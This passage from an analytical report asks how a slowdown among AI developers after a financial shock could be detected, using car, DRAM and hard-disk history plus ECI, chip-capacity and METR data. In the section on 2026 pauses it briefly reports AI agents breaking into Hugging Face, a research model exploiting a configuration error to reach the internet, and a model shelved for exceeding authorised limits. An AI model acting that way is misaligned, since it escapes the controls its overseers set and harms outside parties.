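Bresnahan and Raff (1991), in *Intra-Industry Heterogeneity and the Great Depression*, studied the closures by matching each plant's original forms across the 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935 Censuses of Manufactures. This let them separate changes inside surviving plants from the effect of losing the others.

The plants that closed were very different from those that stayed open. As Langlois summarises the study, Bresnahan and Raff believed that the survivors had adopted mass production and so had lower average costs. Much of the change in the industry's average productivity therefore came from which plants survived. This resembles the "cleansing" view of recessions, but Bresnahan and Raff also found that, among the plants that stayed open, output did not seem to shift towards those with lower costs, which doesn't fit that view.

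The survivors' output per worker was below average during the slump, probably because they laid off fewer workers relative to their fall in output than the failing firms did. An observer in 1932 could easily have mistaken this for technical decline, but the plants were keeping skilled workers for the recovery.

Changkeun Lee later reexamined the same data and questioned whether efficiency had decided which firms survived. According to Langlois, Lee concluded that size mattered far more than productivity, at least among makers of passenger cars, because larger firms could borrow more easily. If Lee is right, the Depression removed firms without rich backers, including some good ones, which is a worrying precedent for independent AI developers.

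Few new firms replaced the ones that failed. When the industry recovered after 1934, the surviving firms supplied most of the growth.

#### Research during the slump

Cuts to research budgets in the early 1930s did not lead to a lasting decline in research. A survey of American industrial laboratories found that spending held steady through 1931 and then fell, by an average of 27% in 1932. Patents from these years were also less original, which Langlois links to failing banks and expensive credit. After 1933 research expanded quickly, and the number of scientists and engineers in manufacturing grew from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940. These figures cover all of manufacturing, so they may not describe car makers well, but they show that a real cut in research can last two years and have little visible effect on the decade's results. The economist Alexander Field argues that the 1930s may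 have been the most technologically progressive decade of the century in the United States.

### Memory chips after 2008

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory of computers and phones. Its producers had built too many factories and were already losing money when the financial crisis began. Five firms led the market in 2008: Samsung and Hynix of South Korea, Micron of the United States, Elpida of Japan and Qimonda of Germany.

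Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009, after talks on a rescue loan failed. Elpida got through that year with help from the Japanese government but filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012, blaming a strong yen and falling chip prices. Micron completed its purchase of Elpida in July 2013, leaving three large producers with well over 90% of sales between them. The two failures came three years apart, so a count taken a year after the crash would have shown only Qimonda's.

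Progress in memory chips slowed. Chip capacity quadrupled roughly every three years before the late 1990s, then doubled every two or three years in the 2000s. Samsung announced mass production of 4-gigabit chips in 2010, 8-gigabit chips in 2014 and 16-gigabit chips in 2018, so each doubling took about four years.

Lost funding is a poor explanation for the slower pace. Samsung introduced its 4-gigabit chip little more than a year after the worst of the crisis, and the slower pace continued later in the decade, when the surviving producers were making record profits. If a shortage of money had been the cause, its effect should have been greatest in 2009 and then faded.

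Physical limits are the likelier main cause of the slowdown, though weaker competition may have added to it. A DRAM cell stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a smaller capacitor still has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Engineers made capacitors taller and thinner to compensate, which became harder with every generation. Doublings were also slowing before the crisis, when the industry still had many producers. The loss of producers better fits the dates of the long gap between 4 and 8 gigabits, which includes Elpida's collapse and sale, but the dates alone can't show how much weaker competition contributed.

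### Hard disks from 1996 to 2016

The number of hard-disk makers fell from about a dozen to three in twenty years. Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, count six mergers, five other exits and one entry in that period. In the ledger format used for AI developers, 13 makers + 1 entry − 5 exits − 6 mergers = 3 makers (own arithmetic). Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba remained after a final round of deals in 2011 and 2012.

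Market concentration rose unevenly, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, and dividing 10,000 by it gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. The index rose from 806 in 1985 to 2,459 in 2011 and 3,832 in 2013, which is equivalent to a drop from 12.4 equal-sized firms to 4.1 over 26 years, and then to 2.6 in two years (own arithmetic).

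#### How the incentive to innovate is estimated

*Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) examines how strongly a firm would want to innovate depending on how many rivals it had. Nobody can observe this directly, because firms innovate rarely and each number of rivals occurred only once. The 2016 version of the study covers 1,766 monthly decisions by individual firms, of which only about 25 were innovations (own arithmetic). So Igami and Uetake built a model of the industry and used the data to estimate the industry's costs.

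They begin with demand. One gigabyte is much like another, and buyers seldom care who made the disk, so a single demand curve covers the whole market. In Igami and Uetake's 2019 estimates, a 1% fall in price leads buyers to take about 1.04% more storage. If each firm chooses the output that maximises its profit given its rivals' output, its market share reveals its cost:

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.04)

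A firm with 40% of the market must then have a marginal cost of about 62% of the price, and a firm with 10% must have a marginal cost of about 90% of the price (own arithmetic). In this model, an innovation is a step up in productivity, which is inferred from these costs.

Igami and Uetake next estimate what each decision costs. In every period, at most one firm gets a turn, and it can innovate, propose a merger, leave the market or do nothing. If firms seldom innovate even when it would raise their profits a lot, the estimated cost of innovating is high. Igami and Uetake then use these costs to calculate every firm's best choice in each possible situation, working backwards from an assumed end of the industry. These situations include markets with one or two firms, which never occurred in their data.

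#### Where the effect levels off

The incentive to innovate rises steeply between one firm and three. Beyond that, the 2016 version of Igami and Uetake's paper finds a plateau, where extra rivals make little difference overall. In a later summary for LSE Business Review, they say the plateau starts at four or five firms. The difference matters for AI because a fall from six developers to three would have little effect on the incentive to innovate by the first account, but would reduce it by the second.

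The plateau is also an average across firms and years. Among the most productive firms, and in the industry's early years, innovation kept rising as more rivals joined, though by less each time. Among weak firms and in late years, innovation often fell as rivals joined. Frontier AI is a young industry with strong firms, and those are the conditions in which extra rivals still increased innovation.

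Igami and Uetake also simulated different merger rules. If regulators block mergers once three firms are left, which is roughly what they do in practice, the industry produces 48.8 innovations over its remaining life. If they allow mergers all the way to monopoly, it produces 45.5, or 7% fewer. Most of the extra mergers come late, and the average number of firms falls only from 6.2 to 5.8, so the result can't be used to predict the effect of an early monopoly.

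#### What happened to storage density

The main improvement in hard disks was density, the amount of data that fits on each square inch of disk. Engineers expected it to double about every twelve months, a pattern known as Kryder's Law. Igami and Uetake take this trend as given (the slope, in the terms used earlier for AI) and study improvements in a firm's productivity on top of it (the level). Their plateau therefore cannot show whether losing rivals slowed density growth.

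Density growth slowed from roughly 40% a year in the mid-2000s to 10 to 15% a year in the first half of the 2010s. In Igami and Uetake's data, the price of a gigabyte fell from a high of $179 to a low of about 3 cents between 1996 and 2015. If the high and low came at the start and end of that period, the price halved about every 19 months on average (own arithmetic), much slower than the yearly halving that would match a yearly doubling in density.

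A physical limit explains the slowdown better than the last mergers do, though the slowdown began at about the same time as the mergers. Below a certain size, the magnetic grains that store data can flip by themselves at room temperature. The planned remedy, heating each spot with a laser while writing, took many more years to reach large-scale sale. The mergers are a weaker explanation because the drives on sale in 2011 and 2012 came out of research done when there were still five firms.

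Slower progress may have caused some of the mergers. Currie Munce of the disk maker HGST told Igami and Uetake that the industry had to pool its people because further improvement was getting harder. Reggie Murray, who founded another disk maker, said most mergers were meant to kill competitors. Both motives could have applied. If Munce is right, an observer who sees AI developers merge and progress slow shouldn't assume that the mergers caused the slowdown.

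Bennato and colleagues estimated how the last three mergers affected innovation by comparing what each firm did with what it would have done without the deals, based on firms and periods that the mergers had not affected. Research spending rose and patenting fell. Seagate and Toshiba brought out more new models, and Western Digital fewer. The mergers therefore did not cause a general collapse in effort. The results are harder to interpret because regulators kept Western Digital and Hitachi's disk business apart for years after the purchase. The industry had nominally lost a competitor, but the two research teams could not combine.

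### How long the answer took

In each industry, at least one available measurement pointed the right way, though often only after years. The waits below are own estimates.

| Industry | Reliable indicator | Misleading indicator | Wait for a reasonably clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Price and specifications of comparable cars | Official car price index | About six years, to 1935 |
| DRAM | Capacity of the largest mass-produced chip | Market price per bit | About six years, to 2014 |
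| Hard disks | Density of new drives | Price per gigabyte in 2011–12 | Two or three years, to about 2013 |

The official American car price index was badly wrong because it compared cars by brand name, so a better-equipped model with a higher list price counted as a price rise. For one leading make, it showed prices 45% higher in 1935 than in 1925, although Court found that comparable body types had become 9 to 16% cheaper. Car makers did not check the index until 1936, and Court published his alternative in 1939, ten years after the crash. Trade magazines had printed the specifications he needed every year.

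Price per bit fails for a different reason. When rivals disappear, the remaining producers can charge more, so the price may stop falling even as the cost of making each bit continues to drop. DRAM prices rose in 2013 and again in 2016 and 2017. Disk prices are also harder to interpret because floods in Thailand shut down disk factories in late 2011, just as the last big mergers were going through.

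Counts of producers were slow too. The census took place every two years, and officials collected the forms early in the following year (Raff, Bresnahan and colleagues, 2015, *United States Census of Manufactures, Motor Vehicle Industry, 1929-1935*). Bresnahan and Raff considered using a well-known trade directory to trace missing plants, but found that it could still list a plant four or more years after it had closed. Even after searching the trade press, they could not establish what had happened to 30 plants.

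Explaining the changes took much longer. Bresnahan and Raff's study appeared 62 years after the crash, and Bennato and colleagues' study appeared nine years after the last hard-disk mergers. Governments responding to a shock in AI would have to act on the dates and sizes of changes, long before anyone could convincingly explain them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI products change faster than cars or memory chips did. A leading AI model typically keeps first place on the ECI for only weeks, whereas car makers brought out new models once a year and a DRAM generation lasted several years. Observers of AI therefore get many more measurements of the frontier each year and should not have to wait six years for an answer. But changes in funding take time to affect the scores. Developers can keep training on chips they bought before a shock, so scores in the first year after it may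 reflect the old budgets.

These industries also had no equivalent of open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. An AI developer that falls behind can build on open-weight models that trail the leader by a few months, and customers can switch to them if the remaining developers raise prices. Consolidation might therefore weaken competition less in AI than it did in cars, and new developers might find it easier to enter afterwards. This depends on someone continuing to fund the training of open-weight models, and a shock could cut off that funding too.

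Progress in memory chips and disks was easier to measure than progress in AI, because a gigabit is the same amount every year, whereas AI benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Cars are a closer parallel. Court combined several specifications into one score, weighting each by how much it added to a car's price. The ECI does something similar with benchmarks, so its scores depend on which results developers report, much as the old car index depended on which equipment manufacturers included in the list price.

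## Measuring the pace of progress and reading the indicators together

The number of American car makers fell before 1935, when cars were improving quickly, and kept falling afterwards, when the price per horsepower barely changed. Someone who knew only the number of makers could not have told the two periods apart. Counts of AI developers have the same weakness. A count stays the same if every developer slows down together, and it can rise if only the leaders slow down (see the table of predicted signs). To find a slowdown, an analyst has to measure the pace directly, either from the computing power developers use or from what their models can do.

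### Growth of the largest training run

Growth in the largest training runs is an unreliable sign of whether money is short, even though a shortage should limit those runs. Developers no longer publish the figures that outsiders need to estimate compute for the 2026 models. The compute used in the largest run also increases in jumps, so it can stay flat even during an investment boom. Epoch AI estimates that no training run used more compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, from December 2023, until Grok-3's in early 2025.

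In 2024 Epoch AI tested whether the growth of training compute had changed pace. For models that were among the ten largest at release, it fitted several curves, including steady exponential growth and growth that changes rate at one date. It compared the curves using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, then repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples. The curve with a change of rate scored better than steady growth in every resample. Growth had averaged 5.3-fold a year since 2010 but had slowed to 4.2-fold after about 2018.

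The test detected a real slowdown, but six years late. Even then, the likely date of the change ranged from October 2016 to August 2019, and Epoch AI could not identify the cause. The result also depended on two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowered the recent growth rate to 3.3-fold a year.

This test would be of little use for a long time after a shock, because it ignores any break with fewer than ten models on either side. Estimates from short periods are also very imprecise. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year for all notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Those 27 months of data therefore could not rule out a severe slowdown.

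### Chips in use

Developers can hide the size of a training run more easily than they can hide a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use. It converts their chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on peak speed, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The best figures are for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year. An estimate based on OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion gave a similar result. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end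 of 2025, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000.

If OpenAI's capacity began to double each year instead of quadrupling, it would be 16% below the old path after three months, 29% below after six and 50% below after a year (own arithmetic). Given the errors in the estimates, the gap would probably be too small to notice after three months but hard to miss after a year.

These data can also show that a developer is withdrawing. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of xAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The deal would not have changed a table of chip owners. xAI was expanding its second site at the same time, so the deal did not mean it was withdrawing, but a developer that rented out its chips without replacing them would soon be easy to spot.

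Capacity is still an imperfect guide to training. The estimates combine research, training and serving customers, so a developer could stop training large models and use the same chips to serve customers without changing its estimate. They also leave out Chinese developers. Epoch AI infers some figures from spending, so those figures don't independently confirm news about funding. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because both share chips with the rest of their companies.

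Worldwide chip sales would be an even weaker indicator. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if the world's stock stopped growing, the two could keep quadrupling their capacity every year for another 14 to 16 months by taking over the rest of it (own arithmetic). Epoch AI expects this room for growth to run out within a few years, after which the leaders' capacity may grow more slowly even without a shock. An analyst should therefore lower the baseline over time instead of assuming that fourfold growth will continue.

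### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled human would need. This "time horizon" has doubled about every four months in recent years. METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its older set of tasks, because the best models could solve nearly all of those tasks.

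The uncertainty was already very large below that limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the usual pace. If the pace halved, the time horizon after a year would be about 2.8 times shorter than on the old trend (own arithmetic), a much smaller difference than between 5 and 66 hours.

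On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks take humans far longer than the old ones. The 16-hour limit should therefore apply only to the older set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take humans about a working week and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that progress had not slowed by the autumn.

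The pace of progress is hard to measure partly because it depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up by a factor of two to three on three of four measures once reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

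The models do worse on those of METR's new tasks that need judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. If so, benchmarks may overstate the pace both before and after a shock. They can still detect a change in pace, but a change that appears on only one measure may reflect that measure more than the frontier.

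### How long a halved slope takes to stand out

The highest ECI score is the most useful public measure of pace, because every model that took the lead has a date and a score. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 and found a rise of 14 points a year. It had earlier estimated a rise of 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

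The table compares each record with the line. The last column shows how far the previous record was behind the line on the day before the new one was set. The last two columns are our own calculations.

| Record model | Released | Score | Trend | Difference | Old record's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 | 4.3 |
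| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 | 1.0 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
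| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 | 0.2 |

The records stay close to the line, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. New records arrived every 53 days on average, but the gaps ranged from 16 to 104 days.

Suppose the frontier has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly halves to 7.5. The best score would be 3.75 points below the old trend after six months and 7.5 points below it after twelve. If the original pace was 14 points a year, the shortfalls would be 3.5 and 7 points.

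Six months would not be enough to tell reliably whether the pace had halved. The standing record was 4.3 points behind the trend in December 2024 and 3.7 points behind in November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Both times, the next record was simply late. If the pace halved, the shortfall would take about seven months to exceed 4.3 points.

It is better to check progress against the trend only when a new record arrives. Epoch AI calculates a 90% prediction band for the next record. The lower edge of the band was 3.0 points below the trend in June 2026 and will be 3.7 points below it by January 2027. If the pace of progress halved in June, a typical record would therefore fall just outside the band in December, although a slightly better one would still be inside it.

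Fitting a new line to several records takes about as long. If the date of the halving is known and records keep arriving every 53 days with the usual scatter, the change in slope reaches about three standard errors at the fourth new record, seven months after the halving. If records arrive half as often, which is plausible when progress slows, the change is almost as clear after seven months but is based on only two records (own arithmetic). An analyst who also has to estimate the date would need longer.

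A milder slowdown takes much longer to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that if training compute stayed constant, better methods would still raise the frontier about half as fast as it rises now. On the paper's central figures, if compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, the frontier would rise about three quarters as fast as before, and the shortfall would take about 14 months to exceed 4.3 points (own arithmetic). This assumes that developers keep finding better methods at the same rate, which is doubtful because they also need chips for experiments. The paper's estimates of how much methods contribute also range widely, from about a fifth to nine tenths of current progress.

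The same paper tested its method for detecting a change of pace on simulated data. With moderate noise, the method found a doubling of the slope within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. If one shock in five really slowed progress, and a similar method detected 90% of those slowdowns with the same 38% false-alarm rate, only about 37% of its alarms would be correct (own arithmetic). A halving should also be harder to detect than a doubling, because it changes the slope half as much and produces fewer records.

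On real data, the method estimated that progress accelerated by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. This was just under the paper's threshold of two, so strictly it did not count as a detection.

### Why funding and chip orders move before scores

A shortage of money takes time to affect the scores. Borrowing costs can jump within days, and a developer may cut its chip orders within weeks, but chips it has already ordered keep arriving. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered hardware into use in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. A large training run then takes about three more months, followed by testing and release.

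Builders will usually finish a data centre that is well under way. They can't recover the money they have spent by stopping, so they compare only the remaining cost with the expected rent. Lenders may also think finishing is worthwhile, since CoreWeave still expected to pay far less for a loan secured by its chips than for unsecured borrowing. A complete freeze in lending could still stop half-built projects, particularly those whose builders have not yet bought the chips.

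Even a developer that stops increasing its spending would keep adding capacity. The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100s, roughly tripled in 2025, and the same money buys about 30% more computing power each year. If spending then stayed flat, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out (own arithmetic). Growth would slow, but scores in the first few months could easily reflect capacity that developers ordered before the shock.

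New orders should therefore change direction first, then capacity, then scores. So if scores flatten while orders and capacity are still growing as planned, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason.

### The pauses of 2026

The most likely cause of a false alarm is a model that nobody outside the company can use. Public scores cover only released models, so readers cannot tell from them whether a developer has stopped improving or is withholding its best work.

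This nearly happened in the summer of 2026. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed to have paused, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both held models back. He thought they might be worried about safety, but also mentioned that they might want to control spending before going public or be short of computing power.

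At that point, 71 days had passed since the last ECI record, and the best score was 2.2 points behind the trend, close to the table's median shortfall of 2.0. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and scored 166, slightly above the trend of 165.3. The 86-day gap between records was long, but two earlier gaps had been longer (own arithmetic).

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on models meant for release, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks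 in the summer, and its chief executive later described a six-week delay to its next model.

These pauses were too short to show up in the trend. At 14 points a year, 11 days of lost progress amounts to 0.4 points, two weeks to 0.5 and six weeks to 1.6 (own arithmetic). Even these figures are probably too high for pauses that stopped only part of a company's work.

A withheld model could have a larger effect. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the leading developer withholds a model for six months and nobody else sets a record, the best public score falls 7 points behind the trend, the same shortfall that a halved pace of progress would produce in a year. The score jumps back when the developer releases the model or its successor, whereas a real slowdown leaves a lasting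 gap.

In this case, rivals kept advancing the frontier. Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model, as described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Hong (2026) confirms in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models top the ECI.

The best score also doesn't measure reductions in the cost of running a model. OpenAI says in its announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on one test of professional work and cost less than a third as much to run. A developer that is short of money might concentrate on making its models cheaper instead of better. Its scores would then rise more slowly even though its research was going well.

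### Telling the causes apart

Funding and capacity data can help distinguish a shortage of money from the other explanations. The table shows the pattern we expect when public scores fall behind the trend (own reasoning).

| Cause | Borrowing costs | Leaders' computing capacity | Price of renting chips | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | rise and stay high | grows more slowly | falls | keep falling behind |
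| Shortage of chips | little change | grows more slowly | rises | recover when supply does |
| Safety pause or withheld model | little change | keeps growing | little change | jump back after a release |
| Technical limits | little change at first | keeps growing | little change | new models arrive on time but gain little |

Chip rental prices can help distinguish a shortage of chips, which should raise them, from a shortage of money, which should lower them. Prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. If scores had been flat at that time, a shortage of chips would have been a better explanation than a shortage of money.

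A company in financial trouble might also describe a spending cut as a safety measure. But a company that pauses only for safety will still need its chips afterwards, so it should keep most of its orders and rental contracts. If a company cancels orders or rents out its chips for long periods, financial trouble is the more likely reason. Financial data could not distinguish an agreement between developers to slow down from safety pauses at several companies at once.

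There is no slowdown yet, although both possible causes of one were present in late 2026. Safety pauses came in the summer and in September, and borrowing costs rose from October. Globaia's score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 is five or six points above the trend for November, close to the upper edge of Epoch AI's prediction band. OpenAI and Anthropic had secured much of the computing power behind these models before lenders became nervous.

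A jump like this makes a later slowdown harder to see. If the pace halved immediately after Claude Fable 5.2, the old trend line would take nine or ten months to catch up with the best score (own arithmetic). Someone who only checked whether scores were above the line would miss the slowdown until late summer 2027.

### Two shocks with the same three exits

In this invented example, eight developers have best ECI scores of 170, 168, 167, 165, 164, 163, 162 and 161 when a shock begins. The developers with scores of 168, 165 and 163 leave after two, five and ten months respectively. Nobody trains models on their chips. In both cases, borrowing costs for data centres rise by four percentage points.

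In the first case, lenders soon return and the survivors continue as before. Their scores rise by 15 points and their chip capacity quadruples each year, and their largest training runs grow fivefold.

In the second case, lenders don't provide funding. The survivors cut their chip orders immediately, and from month 3 their capacity only doubles each year. From month 6 their scores rise by 7.5 points a year, METR's time horizon doubles every eight months instead of every four, and the largest training run grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

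A single figure in the table means both cases give the same result. Where they differ, the first case comes before the slash. Bold marks the first date at which an indicator differs between the cases (own example and arithmetic).

| Indicator | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names on registers and lists that keep old developers | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Active developers within 10 ECI points of the leader | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
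| Active developers above a tenth of the largest run | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Exits recorded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gap from first to fifth, in ECI points | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Time lag of the fifth developer, in months | 5.6 | 6.4 | **7.2 / 10.2** | 7.2 / 13.2 |
| Leader's new chip orders, as % of the old plan | **100 / 42** | 100 / 35 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 18 |
| Rise in borrowing costs, in percentage points | 4 | **1 / 4** | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
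| Leader's chip capacity (1 at the start) | 1.4 | **2.0 / 1.7** | 4.0 / 2.4 | 8.0 / 3.4 |
| Largest training run (1 at the start) | 1.5 | 2.2 | **5.0 / 3.3** | 11.2 / 5.0 |
| Best ECI score | 173.8 | 177.5 | **185.0 / 181.3** | 192.5 / 185.0 |
| METR time horizon (1 at the start) | 1.7 | 2.8 | **8.0 / 4.8** | 22.6 / 8.0 |

The counts are always the same in both cases, even after a year and a half and with perfect records of every exit. The fifth developer's time lag does differ, but one late release could also add three months to it.

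Chip orders differ first, at month 3, but developers rarely publish them, so an outsider might have to wait for the capacity estimates. At month 6 the difference in capacity is only 16%, which errors in Epoch AI's estimates could easily hide. By month 12 the leader has 40% less capacity than in the first case, which is much easier to detect. Borrowing costs also differ by month 6, but on their own they only show that money is scarce.

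Scores take longer to show the slowdown. At month 12 the best ECI score is 3.75 points lower in the second case, which is less than the largest shortfall in ordinary times, 4.3 points. The gap passes that level at about month 13 and reaches 7.5 points by month 18, when the slowdown would be obvious unless the leader were withholding a model. The time horizons differ by a factor of 2.8 at month 18, but an estimate as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 might still not reveal the difference.

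The gap between first and fifth would be more useful if the slowdown affected only the leader. If the other survivors kept their old pace, the gap would narrow from 9 points to 5.25 at month 12 and 1.5 at month 18.

A purchase could hide the slowdown for much longer. Suppose the leader had also bought a developer of its own size at month 6, and pooling their chips had added 6.25 points, or five months of progress. Its score would stay above the old trend until month 16, and the shortfall would not exceed 4.3 points until about month 23 (own arithmetic).
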